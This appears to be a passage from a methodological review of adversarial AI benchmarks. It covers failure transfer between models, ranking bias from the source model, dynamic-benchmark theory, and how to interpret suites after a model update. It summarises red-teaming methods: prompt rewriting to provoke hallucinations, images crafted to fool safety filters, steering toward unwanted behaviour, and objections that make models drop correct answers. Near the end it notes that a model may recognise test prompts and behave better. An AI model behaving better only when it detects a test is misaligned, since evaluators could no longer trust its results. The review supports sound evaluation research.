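Experts can tell hard items from wrong ones by solving each item before they see the reference answer or any model's answer. If several of them independently reach the reference answer, the item is sound, however many models fail it. If they agree on a different answer, the reference is probably wrong. If they disagree, or find that the item omits a necessary condition, it may still be interesting but can't be used to mark answers right or wrong. An expert who can't solve the item provides no evidence about whether it is valid.

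Few audits are this strict. In the four physics audits of failed questions, reviewers saw the reference answer, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, any of which could have swayed them. Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 questions and chose different classes for 56, which went to a third reviewer. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether the fault lay in the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

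*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used a better design to check a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. Experts saw each question, the structure of the database and the reference query, but no model's answer. They reviewed all 73 questions that an earlier check had flagged, plus random samples of 40 from the 130 that had rejected answers but no flag and 40 from the 305 on which no model's answer had been rejected. Weighting each group by its size gave an interval of 12.2% to 22.8% for the share of defective reference queries. Three quarters of the variance came from the 305 questions, which an audit of failures would have left out.

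Repairing an item is another way to find out why models failed it. If the item was hard, most models should still fail it after the repair. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues had changed, compared with 43.3% on the corrected exam as a whole. Many of these questions had evidently passed the original filter because they were faulty, not because they were hard. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and correct errors, which may have made some of the new reference answers closer to the answers models tend to give.

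Some hard items remain after correction. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol got fewer than two of four attempts right on 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected sets. On one of these, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

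## Whether failures found in one model recur in others

Suppose a builder has removed the faulty items from a suite, leaving only items the source model really got wrong. When other people run the suite on other models, the meaning of their results depends on *transfer*, the extent to which a new model fails the same items as the source model.

### Three measures of transfer

Researchers measure transfer in three main ways:

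- **Average score:** the new model's failure rate, or its mean score, on the whole suite.
- **Overlap:** how far two models fail the same items. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that both models fail by the number that at least one of them fails.
- **Item-level correlation:** whether the items on which one model does worst are also those on which the other does worst. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

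For the average score, let *p* again be the source model's failure probability on an item, which is also the item's chance of getting into a suite made from one run of the pool, and let *q* be the new model's failure probability. The new model's expected failure rate on the suite is

E[*pq*] / E[*p*] = E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*) / E[*p*].

E[*q*] is the new model's base failure rate. The covariance is positive if the new model tends to fail on the same items as the source model, so the last term is the amount that shared weaknesses add to that rate. If the two models are identical, *q* equals *p*, and the formula gives the source model's rerun rate.

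In the 10,000-prompt example, the source model failed 360 prompts and would fail about 33% of those on a rerun. The table compares that rerun with one run of a new model on the same 360 prompts. The new model has the same base failure rate of 3.6% and the same mix of easy and hard prompts, but the prompts that are hard for it may be different. "Half shared" means the two models have the same failure probability on a random half of the prompts and unrelated failure probabilities on the rest.

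| New model's weaknesses | Failure rate on the suite | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3.6% | 3% | 0 |
| Half shared | 18% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Identical | 33% | 51% | 0.52 |

Even with identical weaknesses, the overlap is only 51% and the correlation 0.52, because each run includes some random variation. A study that reports a correlation of 0.3 between two models should therefore also report the correlation between the source model's results and those from a rerun of the same model.

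The average failure rate can look like strong transfer even when the correlation and overlap are low. A weaker model that fails 33% of all prompts, regardless of which ones the source model fails, will fail 33% of the suite, just as an identical model would. But the correlation will be zero, and the overlap will be about 20%, the level expected by chance. Without the new model's base failure rate, readers can't tell from the average whether the models share weaknesses or the new model is weaker in general.

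### Similar averages, different failures

Builders who edit prompts can also raise the average by making the prompts harder for every model. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, give the most detailed evidence on this. They took 500 seed prompts from seven datasets on topics from cooking to law, each with a source text for the model to rely on. They then searched separately for two kinds of hallucination: claims that go beyond the source (extrinsic) and errors in interpreting or reasoning about it (intrinsic). That made 1,000 searches, each of which ran as follows:

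1. The target model answers the prompt.
2. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 and explains the score.
3. An editor model rewrites the prompt in the light of the answer, the score and the explanation.
4. The target answers the new prompt. From the second rewrite on, it also sees the judge's comments on its previous answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.
5. The search stops after five rewrites, or earlier if the score falls twice in a row, and keeps the rewrite that got the highest score.

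In the main experiment, Mistral 7B was both the target and the editor, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The mean score rose from 25 to 82 for extrinsic hallucinations and from 29 to 79 for intrinsic ones. The first rewrite added about 25 points on average, and later rewrites added another 29. Some of the later gain is probably luck, since the search keeps the highest of several scores.

Lee and colleagues then replayed 200 of the finished prompts, unchanged, on Mistral Nemo 12B, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. If we call a score of at least 80 a severe failure, Mistral 7B had 107 severe failures and the other four had between 111 and 114, so on average the failures transferred fully.

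The item-level results were very different, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.04 to 0.19. Their severe failures overlapped by 40% to 47%, but sets of these sizes would overlap by 37% to 40% by chance. Twenty prompts caused severe failures in all five models, compared with about 11 expected by chance, and 33 did so in exactly one model, compared with about 21 expected. The models therefore shared some weaknesses, but a severe failure in one model did little to predict a severe failure in another on the same prompt.

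A further test by Lee and colleagues helps explain the similar averages. They had the editor rewrite 100 new examples, once for each kind of hallucination, without seeing any answers or scores. As in the main experiment, it mostly cut context and removed instructions against making unsupported claims. Of the 200 rewrites, 77 still produced a severe failure. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from the editor's general habits, which could cause failures in any model, rather than from anything it learned about Mistral 7B.

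The low correlations may also partly reflect noise. Mistral 7B had severe failures on 54% of the replayed prompts, compared with 76% of all 1,000 prompts at selection. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference, but regression to the mean would lower the rate if the model answered the saved prompts afresh. The judge also adds noise. Its scores for 50 answers correlated at 0.68 with an expert's. Lee and colleagues repeated whole searches with different random seeds, but they don't report how well two sets of Mistral 7B's answers to the same saved prompts correlate, so we don't know the highest correlation to expect between two models.

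Faulty prompts are another possible reason for high averages, since a prompt that demands missing information can mislead every model. An expert checked 50 of the edited prompts and found that 43 were still answerable from the source, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. In a separate human evaluation, 39 of 50 were answerable without outside information. These faults are less damaging than a wrong answer key, because the judge was instructed to give a 0 to a model that correctly said the source was insufficient.

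Not all the failures came from faulty prompts. Lee and colleagues used models to apply stricter checks, including whether the edit had preserved the source and whether the prompt was logically consistent. Of the 219 prompts that passed, 89 (41%) had still led to an answer with unsupported claims. The researchers say that even these results don't show how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because the study measured "vulnerability under controlled pressure, rather than prevalence".

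### Transfer between stronger and weaker models

In Lee and colleagues' replay, all five models did about equally badly. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of assistants that answer questions about meetings, found much larger differences between models. The study's program tracks which kinds of question, such as those about who said what, have produced bad answers, and writes more questions where failures seem likely. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure.

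They searched separately against three models and then put each model's failed questions to the others, along with two models that they had not searched against. The columns of this table show which model first failed the questions, and the rows show how often each of the others failed them:

| New model | 177 questions from GPT-5.2-chat | 349 questions from GPT-4.1 | 523 questions from GPT-4.1-mini |
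|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | – | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | – | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 53% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 62% |

Failure rates depend more on the new model than on the source model. Llama-3.3-70B failed between 62% and 67% of the questions from each source model, while GPT-5.2-chat never failed more than 20%. A new model's general weakness explains only part of the recurrence. GPT-5.2-chat failed only 5.2% of the questions in the search aimed at it, but 17% and 20% of the questions that weaker models had failed, which is evidence that some questions are hard for more than one model.

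Failures transferred much more often from stronger to weaker GPT models than in the other direction. Khairy and colleagues say this is because the strongest model fails on subtle questions that no model handles. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave acceptable answers to nearly half of those questions.

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the two models have different base failure rates. Transfer from a strong model to a weak one is E[*pq*] / E[*p*], and transfer the other way is E[*pq*] / E[*q*]. The numerators are the same, so the ratio of the transfer rates equals the ratio of the base failure rates. In the searches, GPT-4.1-mini failed 2.9 times as often as GPT-5.2-chat (15.3% against 5.2%), and transfer from GPT-5.2-chat to GPT-4.1-mini was 3.2 times the transfer the other way (54% against 17%). The match is only approximate because the searches were not random samples, but most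 of the asymmetry would appear even if there were nothing special about the strong model's failures.

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) used a program that reads a model's earlier answers and writes new questions to exploit its mistakes. Questions aimed at strong models generally transferred to weaker ones. The exception was o1-mini on a test of whether its forecasts were consistent with one another. Other models found the questions aimed at o1-mini easier than those aimed at much weaker models. The researchers suggest this may be because o1-mini is a weak forecaster despite its strong results elsewhere. A model that fails many questions in a field will also fail easy ones, which other models will get right.

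Khairy and colleagues also found 124 questions, 11.8% of the total, that all five models failed, and they recommend these as an especially strong test. But questions that every model fails are the most likely to be faulty, so they most need checking by hand.

In *ADVERSABENCH*, Khandelwal (2026) used a program to rewrite 45 seed prompts until Llama 3.1 8B failed on all of them. Khandelwal then gave 15 of the rewritten prompts to the stronger Llama 3.3 70B and concluded that they exploit general patterns of behaviour rather than the weaknesses of a small model.

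The evidence that failures recur in other models is thin. Khandelwal calls the review of the 15 answers preliminary and says that a "substantial fraction" of the tricks transferred, without giving a number. If 8 of the 15 did, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 79%. The 70B model was also hardly independent, because it was the main writer of the rewrites and one of the three judges that confirmed the original failures. Transfer was highest for prompts with ambiguous or conflicting instructions, such as a seed that asks for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. If a strong model fails such a prompt, the cause may be the prompt rather than a weakness it shares with the smaller model.

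### Comparing the source model with itself

The transfer table for meeting assistants omits each source model's results on its own questions. The study's overall results, however, add up only if each model is counted as failing 100% of the questions from its own search. This puts GPT-4.1's failure rate at 58.5%. Leaving out its own questions would lower the rate to about 38%, enough to change its place in the rankings, which the next section covers. Rerunning each model on its own questions would show how many of these failures recur. In Hou and colleagues' study of rewritten maths problems, only about half did.

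Studies of altered images more often include the source model. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), images altered to make one safety filter reject harmless content succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on that filter and at most 3.7% of the time on others, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the filters encode images. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that find the right place to click on a screen. Images altered to mislead the first model also misled the second in 39% or 55% of cases, depending on the method, but images altered to mislead the second misled the first in only 14% to 17%. These attacks fit an image to one model's internal workings, so we expect them to transfer less well than a question in plain English.

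Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, also compare each model with itself, but they measure how probable answers are under each model. Their tool extends Bloom by steering the target's choice of words towards an unwanted behaviour as it writes. Across four models, a model gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its own resulting answers an average probability of 59% to 68%, compared with 44% to 55% for tokens in another model's answers.

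Skapars and Manino conclude that the answers transfer poorly. The other models never answered the prompts in this test, so it doesn't show that the *prompts* transfer poorly. Two models could give equally dangerous medical advice in reply to the same question even if each assigns a low probability to the other's wording.

### What predicts shared failures

Most evidence on why some models fail together comes from fixed sets of questions that nobody selected by probing a single model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,000. When two models in the larger group both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, they did so 60% of the time, compared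 with 33% at random.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often when they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points on the larger set), shared a base architecture (about 8 points) or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this last result. If the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake.

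These results suggest that a suite should transfer best to the source model's close relatives, but they don't prove it. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models had already got wrong, whereas transfer depends on whether the new model gets them wrong at all. In Lee and colleagues' replay, family made no visible difference to the average. The two other Mistral models had 114 and 111 severe failures, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini had the same two counts.

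*FailureScope* (2026) gives more direct evidence that weaknesses are partly general and partly specific to groups of similar models. The researchers used other models' results to predict which tasks a model would fail. Each method's score is the chance that it ranked a task the model failed as riskier than one it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A majority vote of the other models, which captures how hard a task is in general, scored 0.74, while using only the most similar model scored 0.88. Predictions were less reliable for older models with few recorded results.

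Item-level correlations on fixed tasks can also be much higher than those Lee and colleagues found. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), the average correlation between two models' failures ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the kind of coding task. Differences in task selection and scoring could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that models have more in common in coding than in hallucination. Coding tasks usually have checkable answers, and a fixed set can include tasks that almost every model passes, which raises the correlation. The hallucination prompts had all been through a search for failures, and a noisier judge scored the responses.

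How researchers define an error can also raise the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, where the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, because the outcome of each question is the same for both.

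### Detecting a fault and measuring a failure rate

Adaptively chosen tests can transfer very well when used to detect faults. In *FAULTLENS*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) studied 20 automatically generated programs that decide which database indexes to switch on. They planted faults in the programs, such as a shifted threshold or a missed time period, and ran every version on 1,620 to 2,700 test inputs. They then ranked the inputs by how many additional faults each exposed in the first three generations of programs, alternating these with inputs chosen only for variety. The top 32 inputs caught 576 of 582 faults (99.0%) in the two later generations.

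However, 32 random inputs did nearly as well, catching 95.6%. The adaptive ranking mattered more with fewer inputs. Eight inputs chosen only by past faults caught 96.4%, compared with 76.9% for eight random inputs.

This problem is easier than transfer between language models for several reasons. The programs give the same output every time, and an input exposes a fault whenever the output differs from the original program's, so neither chance nor a judge's mistakes affect the result. The later programs did the same job as the earlier ones and contained the same kinds of planted fault. Liu and colleagues also count a fault as caught if any one of the 32 inputs exposes it. The 360-prompt suite would meet a similar standard even for a new model with unrelated weaknesses, because that model would be expected to fail about 13 of the prompts.

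Liu and colleagues left one kind of fault out of the ranking stage and tested only on that kind. On average, 32 inputs chosen purely for how well they had caught past faults caught 84.6% of the new ones. Mixing in inputs chosen for variety, without looking at any results, raised this to 94.9%. The first set was thus partly overfitted to the known faults, and the mix recovered most of the loss.

A model can also pass an existing suite and still have the weakness the suite was built to expose, because the suite's wording no longer triggers it. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has answered correctly will back down when the user insists it is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B failed none of the 73 conversations in an existing benchmark. The researchers then trained a small model to write the user's objections,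 rewarding it whenever the target model backed down. Its objections succeeded in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the target and the number of objections allowed. On a second task, remembering a user's stated preferences, the existing tests found more failures than the trained model did for three of the five targets.

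## How the model used for selection changes the ranking of models

On a suite made from one model's failures, a new model's expected failure rate is its base failure rate plus a term for the weaknesses it shares with the source model. This term differs between models, so both their scores and their ranking can be wrong.

Take the 360 failed prompts from the 10,000-prompt example again, and add an unrelated model that fails 10% of ordinary prompts:

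| Model | Base failure rate | Failure rate on the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, answers already recorded | 3.6% | 100% |
| Source model, rerun | 3.6% | 33% |
| Relative that shares half its weaknesses | 3.6% | 18% |
| Unrelated, weaker model | 10% | 10% |

The unrelated model is nearly three times as likely to fail in ordinary use, but it comes first on the suite.

Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants has reversals of this kind. The first column below gives each model's overall failure rate, and the second gives its failure rate without any questions found by searching against that model. Both columns can be calculated, to within rounding, from the transfer rates in the previous section.

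| Model | All questions | Without its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 32% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 53% |

GPT-4.1 moves ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-4.1-mini moves ahead of Llama-3.3-70B. Both changes hold when the models in each pair answer the same questions. This correction may still be too small, because the remaining questions all come from failures of other GPT models, which may share weaknesses with the model being scored.

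### Filtering the same data with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the ranking depends on the source model. They filtered four existing datasets separately with each of 18 source models, then ran all 18 models on every filtered version. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

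Their filter was AFLite, an algorithm that removes items a simple classifier can answer from the source model's internal representation of the text. They adapted it so that the test items never trained the classifiers:

1. Train the source model on a small part of the training data.
2. Use it to turn every training and test item into a list of numbers.
3. Split the training items at random many times, and each time train a simple classifier to predict the answers in one part from those numbers.
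4. Let each classifier predict the answers to the other training items and to all the test items.
5. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were right.
6. Remove every test item whose score reaches a threshold, along with a limited number of the most predictable training items.
7. Repeat until too few training items qualify for removal.

The models scored on the final test were separate copies, trained on the full training data. AFLite therefore never selected an item because the tested copy had failed it. A low score for the source model must come from weaknesses that two copies of the same base model share, not from a chance error in one recorded answer.

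Filtering lowered scores for nearly every model, and filtering with stronger source models lowered them further. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test data. After filtering with the strongest source model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less.

The order of the models also changed with the source model. Almost every model dropped several places when Phang and colleagues filtered the data with its own base model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom, and no model rose. The order of the other models was unstable too, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense datasets, the stronger models mostly stayed near the top.

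Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable order. Filtering with a strong source model leaves mostly items on which every model does little better than guessing, so a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. On the most heavily filtered MNLI data, all the models scored between 35% and 45%. If 18 models were spread evenly over that range, they would be about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the models' order would be noise.

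Noise can't explain why models fell in the ranking when their own base model was used for filtering. Noise can only move the top model down, but it should move models in the middle up about as often as down. None of them moved up, which is good evidence that the choice of source model itself affects the ranking.

The items that survived filtering were also the most disputed. MNLI and SNLI include labels from five people for each test item, and the stronger the source model, the less those people agreed on the surviving items. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that disputed items could still be useful if models had to predict how people's answers divide instead of matching the majority. Filtering with several models at once wouldn't remove the disputed items, because they survived whichever model did the filtering.

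### Suites that people write against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write the items for a benchmark known as ANLI, which uses the same task as MNLI. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a statement that would make the source model choose a different label. Other people checked the successful attempts, and only confirmed model errors went into the test sets. The source model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. In those two rounds, each turn used a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa from a set of several, so no single copy was bound to score zero.

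The RoBERTa source models scored 19.3% on the second round's test set and 20.4% on the third's, although guessing would give 33%. Items that are merely hard should leave a model near that level. To score well below it, a model has to be drawn towards wrong answers, and the writers succeeded by finding items that had this effect on RoBERTa. When Phang and colleagues tested models trained only on SNLI and MNLI, most scored near chance on these two rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it.

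Nie and colleagues also trained BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, on the same data, including ANLI's training items. Their accuracies were:

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, no source model | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Round 1, source BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| Round 2, source RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| Round 3, source RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

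RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrinks from 16 points in the first round to about 1 in the later rounds, and XLNet overtakes RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues conclude that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because their original training data differed. But the later rounds are harder for all three models, which could explain some of the narrowing. XLNet's lead in the second round is also small enough to be chance, since the test set has 1,000 items.

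In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) provide a more direct comparison by repeating one procedure with three source models: BiDAF (an older system), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Writers read a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer in the text. The question qualified if the model's answer overlapped too little with the writer's. The resulting benchmark is called AdversarialQA.

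Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary questions and scored them by word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two were nearly equal on ordinary questions (86.9 for BERT and 86.3 for RoBERTa). RoBERTa led 43.5 to 35.9 on the questions that BERT had failed, while BERT led 28.9 to 26.7 on those that RoBERTa had failed. The two suites therefore rank the models in opposite order.

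The source model's low score was partly specific to the copy that the writers had faced, but most of the weakness was common to all copies. The original copies gave no exactly correct answers on their own test sets, by design. Copies retrained on the same data, with a different random initialization and order of examples, got between 12% and 19% exactly right.

### Whether such a suite can rank models at all

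Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that suites built by probing one model reward other models for differing from that source model, even if they are no better. A new model can reach the top by making fewer errors than the source model or by making different ones, because the suite leaves out the items that would expose the different errors. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the source model's training data. They also object that filtering removes items that test skills the source model has mastered, even if the task requires those skills. A new model that lacked them would not score lower on the suite.

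In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman takes the stronger position that such test sets can measure neither the relative nor the absolute performance of models. On absolute performance, he argues that if a model or a human makes any errors or debatable judgements, a tester can drive their score to 0%.

The argument about humans is correct for the person whose errors make up the set, just as the medicine team's chatbot failed every question in its own benchmark. Other people might answer every question correctly.

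On the AdversarialQA questions that RoBERTa had failed, people scored 73.7 for word overlap, compared with 26.7 for new copies of RoBERTa. This is strong evidence that people can usually answer some questions that RoBERTa usually can't. The gap doesn't measure how much better people read in general, because the selection favoured people twice. Bartolo and colleagues kept questions that RoBERTa had failed, then discarded those that none of three other people had answered as the writer did. They calculated the human score from those same people's answers. Collecting questions that one person had failed, then discarding those that a model also failed, could produce a gap in the model's favour.

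The evidence from ANLI and AdversarialQA supports Bowman on relative performance whenever the comparison includes the source model or a closely related one. But "can't measure" is too strong as a general claim. If two new models share the source model's weaknesses to the same extent, the extra term in their failure rates is the same and their order is right on average. In practice, readers can't tell from a list of failures how much each new model has in common with the source.

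Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the best-known defence of the method in *Dynabench*, which introduced a platform where people write items against current models over repeated rounds. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical settings. They accept that the items may depend too heavily on the source model, and propose using several models with different architectures and random starts. They also recommend testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets, but concede that there is no guarantee for future models that had no part in the selection.

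Another objection is that nobody can compare results on a benchmark that keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers in machine translation already accept new test sets every few years and don't compare scores across them. Nie and colleagues similarly say that ANLI's makers can collect another round of data if models start to do well on it.

This answers the objection to comparing scores from different years, but not the objection to comparing two models on the same round. A new translation test is fair to the systems entered as long as nobody chose its sentences because one of those systems had failed on them. Averaging over rounds helps only if the model used to select examples varies, and ANLI used RoBERTa for two of its three rounds. Over all three rounds, XLNet scored 55.1% and RoBERTa 53.7%, although RoBERTa did better on MNLI and on the one round that didn't target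 it.

The two sides are closer on having people search for failures in each model separately and counting unsuccessful attempts in that model's favour. Bowman accepts adversarial collection for comparing the robustness of a known set of models, and Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Dynabench reports a similar quantity, the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of examples people wrote.

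In ANLI, this rate was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. These figures don't compare the source models fairly, because writers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in the others, and the third round added new kinds of text. A fair comparison would give every model the same writers, materials and number of tries.

Phang and colleagues think probing a single source model is a viable way to build harder tests, but they ask researchers to run a wide range of models and not to judge a suite's difficulty by the source model's score. This removes the largest error but leaves a smaller penalty on models related to the source model, which a reader can easily mistake for a real difference in ability.

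### Whether a moving benchmark leads to better models

A benchmark that ranks models unfairly might still help developers improve them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied this mathematically. Their basic model works as follows:

1. Developers train a model on the current benchmark, and its error rate there is at most ε.
2. People find all the inputs on which that model fails.
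3. The next benchmark is an equal mix of the starting data and every set of failures found so far.
4. After the last round, the models vote on each answer and the majority decides.

If a perfect model is also possible and the starting data matches the base distribution, three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

This is because later models learn from earlier models' failures. If ε is 1%, the first model fails on at most 1% of inputs. Those failures make up half of the second benchmark, and ordinary inputs make up the other half. The second model's error on this benchmark is at most 1%, so it can fail on up to 2% of either half. The first two models therefore fail together on at most 0.02% of inputs, although the second model can fail on up to 2% of ordinary inputs.

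The third benchmark has three equal parts, so the third model can fail on up to 3% of each. It therefore fails together with the first model on at most 0.03% of inputs, and with the second on at most 0.06%. The majority vote is wrong only if at least two models fail, so its error is at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11%.

More rounds don't guarantee much more progress. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the parts, there are cases that satisfy the assumptions but leave an error of at least ε²/8. One reason is that each new set of failures makes the others a smaller part of the benchmark. With ten equal parts, a model with 1% error overall could still fail 10% of any one part, so it can do worse on that part than earlier models did.

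This limit applies to the worst case, and some sequences of models could do better. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on SNLI. They kept only items that a previously trained model had answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The majority's error still levelled off above zero.

Random labels make the problem worse because faulty items make up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves, and here people put those failures back into the benchmark. Shirali and colleagues proved that items with random labels can make up a substantial share of the benchmark even if they are rare in the original data. Phang and colleagues' finding about disputed labels is consistent with this.

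A more elaborate design runs three connected sequences of three rounds each and combines the results. It reduces the error to order ε³ but needs nine rounds of data collection. None of these results is about fair ranking, because they measure success by the error of the final vote and never compare competing models.

### Selecting with several models

Many newer benchmarks use a panel of models and drop an item if too many of them answer it correctly. Li proved that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the resulting benchmark, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. If an outside model B replaces model A on the panel, the set of items changes only where one more correct answer would drop the item and exactly one of A and B answers correctly. Compared with the benchmark built with B, the one built with A gains items that A fails and loses items that A passes,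 so A's score on it is lower or the same.

Li then measured this penalty by replaying stored results with randomly chosen panels. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, having a vote lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points in a panel of 8 and by 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the drop was 6.48 points in a panel of 8 and 1.03 points in a panel of 64. Larger panels therefore reduce the penalty, though more slowly on MMLU.

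Some of the penalty applies even to answers that were not used in the vote. BigCodeBench has a detailed and a shorter version of each task. When panels of 8 voted on the detailed versions, their members lost 4.05 points on those versions and 1.24 on the shorter ones. So about two thirds of the penalty came from the particular answers used in the vote, and about one third carried over to new wording.

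The penalty on relatives was smaller. Li compared panels in which four of the eight models came from one family with panels that had one model from that family. Under the concentrated panels, the family's other models, which never voted, did 0.66 points worse relative to similar models from unaffected families. That could change the order of closely ranked models on a leaderboard, but it is much smaller than the drops Phang and colleagues saw with a single source model.

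MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models. Li measured how far panel members' accuracy fell between the full MMLU and the original questions that survived, and compared this with the fall for models outside the panel with similar overall accuracy. The fall was 5.4 points larger for Llama-2-13b and 2.0 points larger for Llama-2-7b, but 1.1 points smaller for Yi-6B. Li's theorem allows the Yi-6B result because the stored answers were not the ones used to filter the questions.

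These data also help distinguish between the two explanations for unstable rankings. Li compared 75 models, five from the panel and 70 not derived from it. Of the 2,775 pairs, 261 changed order when models were ranked on the surviving questions instead of all questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets with the same mix of subjects. But most of these changes involved models that scored near chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random sets. This fits Phang and colleagues' explanation that scores near chance make rankings noisy.

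Li then added 79 models derived from the panel's members. This produced 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance, and in every one the model that lost its lead was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Shared weaknesses are the natural explanation, but MMLU-Pro's makers also removed questions in a later review, and the published data doesn't separate the effects of the two steps.

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that frontier models had failed, so it would be a good place to measure the penalty on newer models, but Li's panel experiments cover only BigCodeBench and MMLU. *JMedEthicBench*, the Japanese suite on medical safety, checks more recent models by comparing 15 from the five families that did the filtering with three from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Two of the filtering families stood out with high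 scores, which *JMedEthicBench* attributes to their strong safety training. That may be right, but comparing groups of different models can't separate a penalty for filtering from a real difference in safety the way Li's method of swapping one panel member at a time can.

Li recommends that a benchmark's makers name the models on the panel and their families, publish the voting rule and each model's results, and report panel members and their relatives separately from other models. Adding more models to the panel doesn't fully replace these steps. On MMLU, the extra penalty from having relatives on the panel ranged from 0.25 to 1.26 points and didn't shrink as the penalty for a model's own vote did. Li also discusses a design by Zheng and Yang, who choose items using models from half of the companies and score only models from the other half. This prevents a model from influencing its own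 test, though it may still be related to a model from another company.

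## What happens to a suite when the model is updated

Developers often rerun an old suite on an updated model to see whether the update helped. In the 10,000-prompt example, the source model would fail about 33% of the 360 prompts it failed the first time if it were rerun on them. Suppose the updated version fails 11% of them. That drop is too big to be chance, but it doesn't show that the updated version fails less often in ordinary use.

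### Four explanations for a lower failure rate

The update may have improved the model's behaviour in general, including on untested prompts. The developer may have patched the listed failures, for instance by training the model on similar cases. The prompts or close copies may have entered the training data, which can happen by accident once a suite is public. Or the model may classify the prompts as a test and behave better for that reason.

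These explanations predict different results outside the old suite:

| Explanation | Old items | Fresh items made the same way | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
| Patched failures | Fewer failures | Fewer where they resemble the patched ones | Fewer of the patched kind only |
| Items in the training data | Fewer failures | Little change | Little change |
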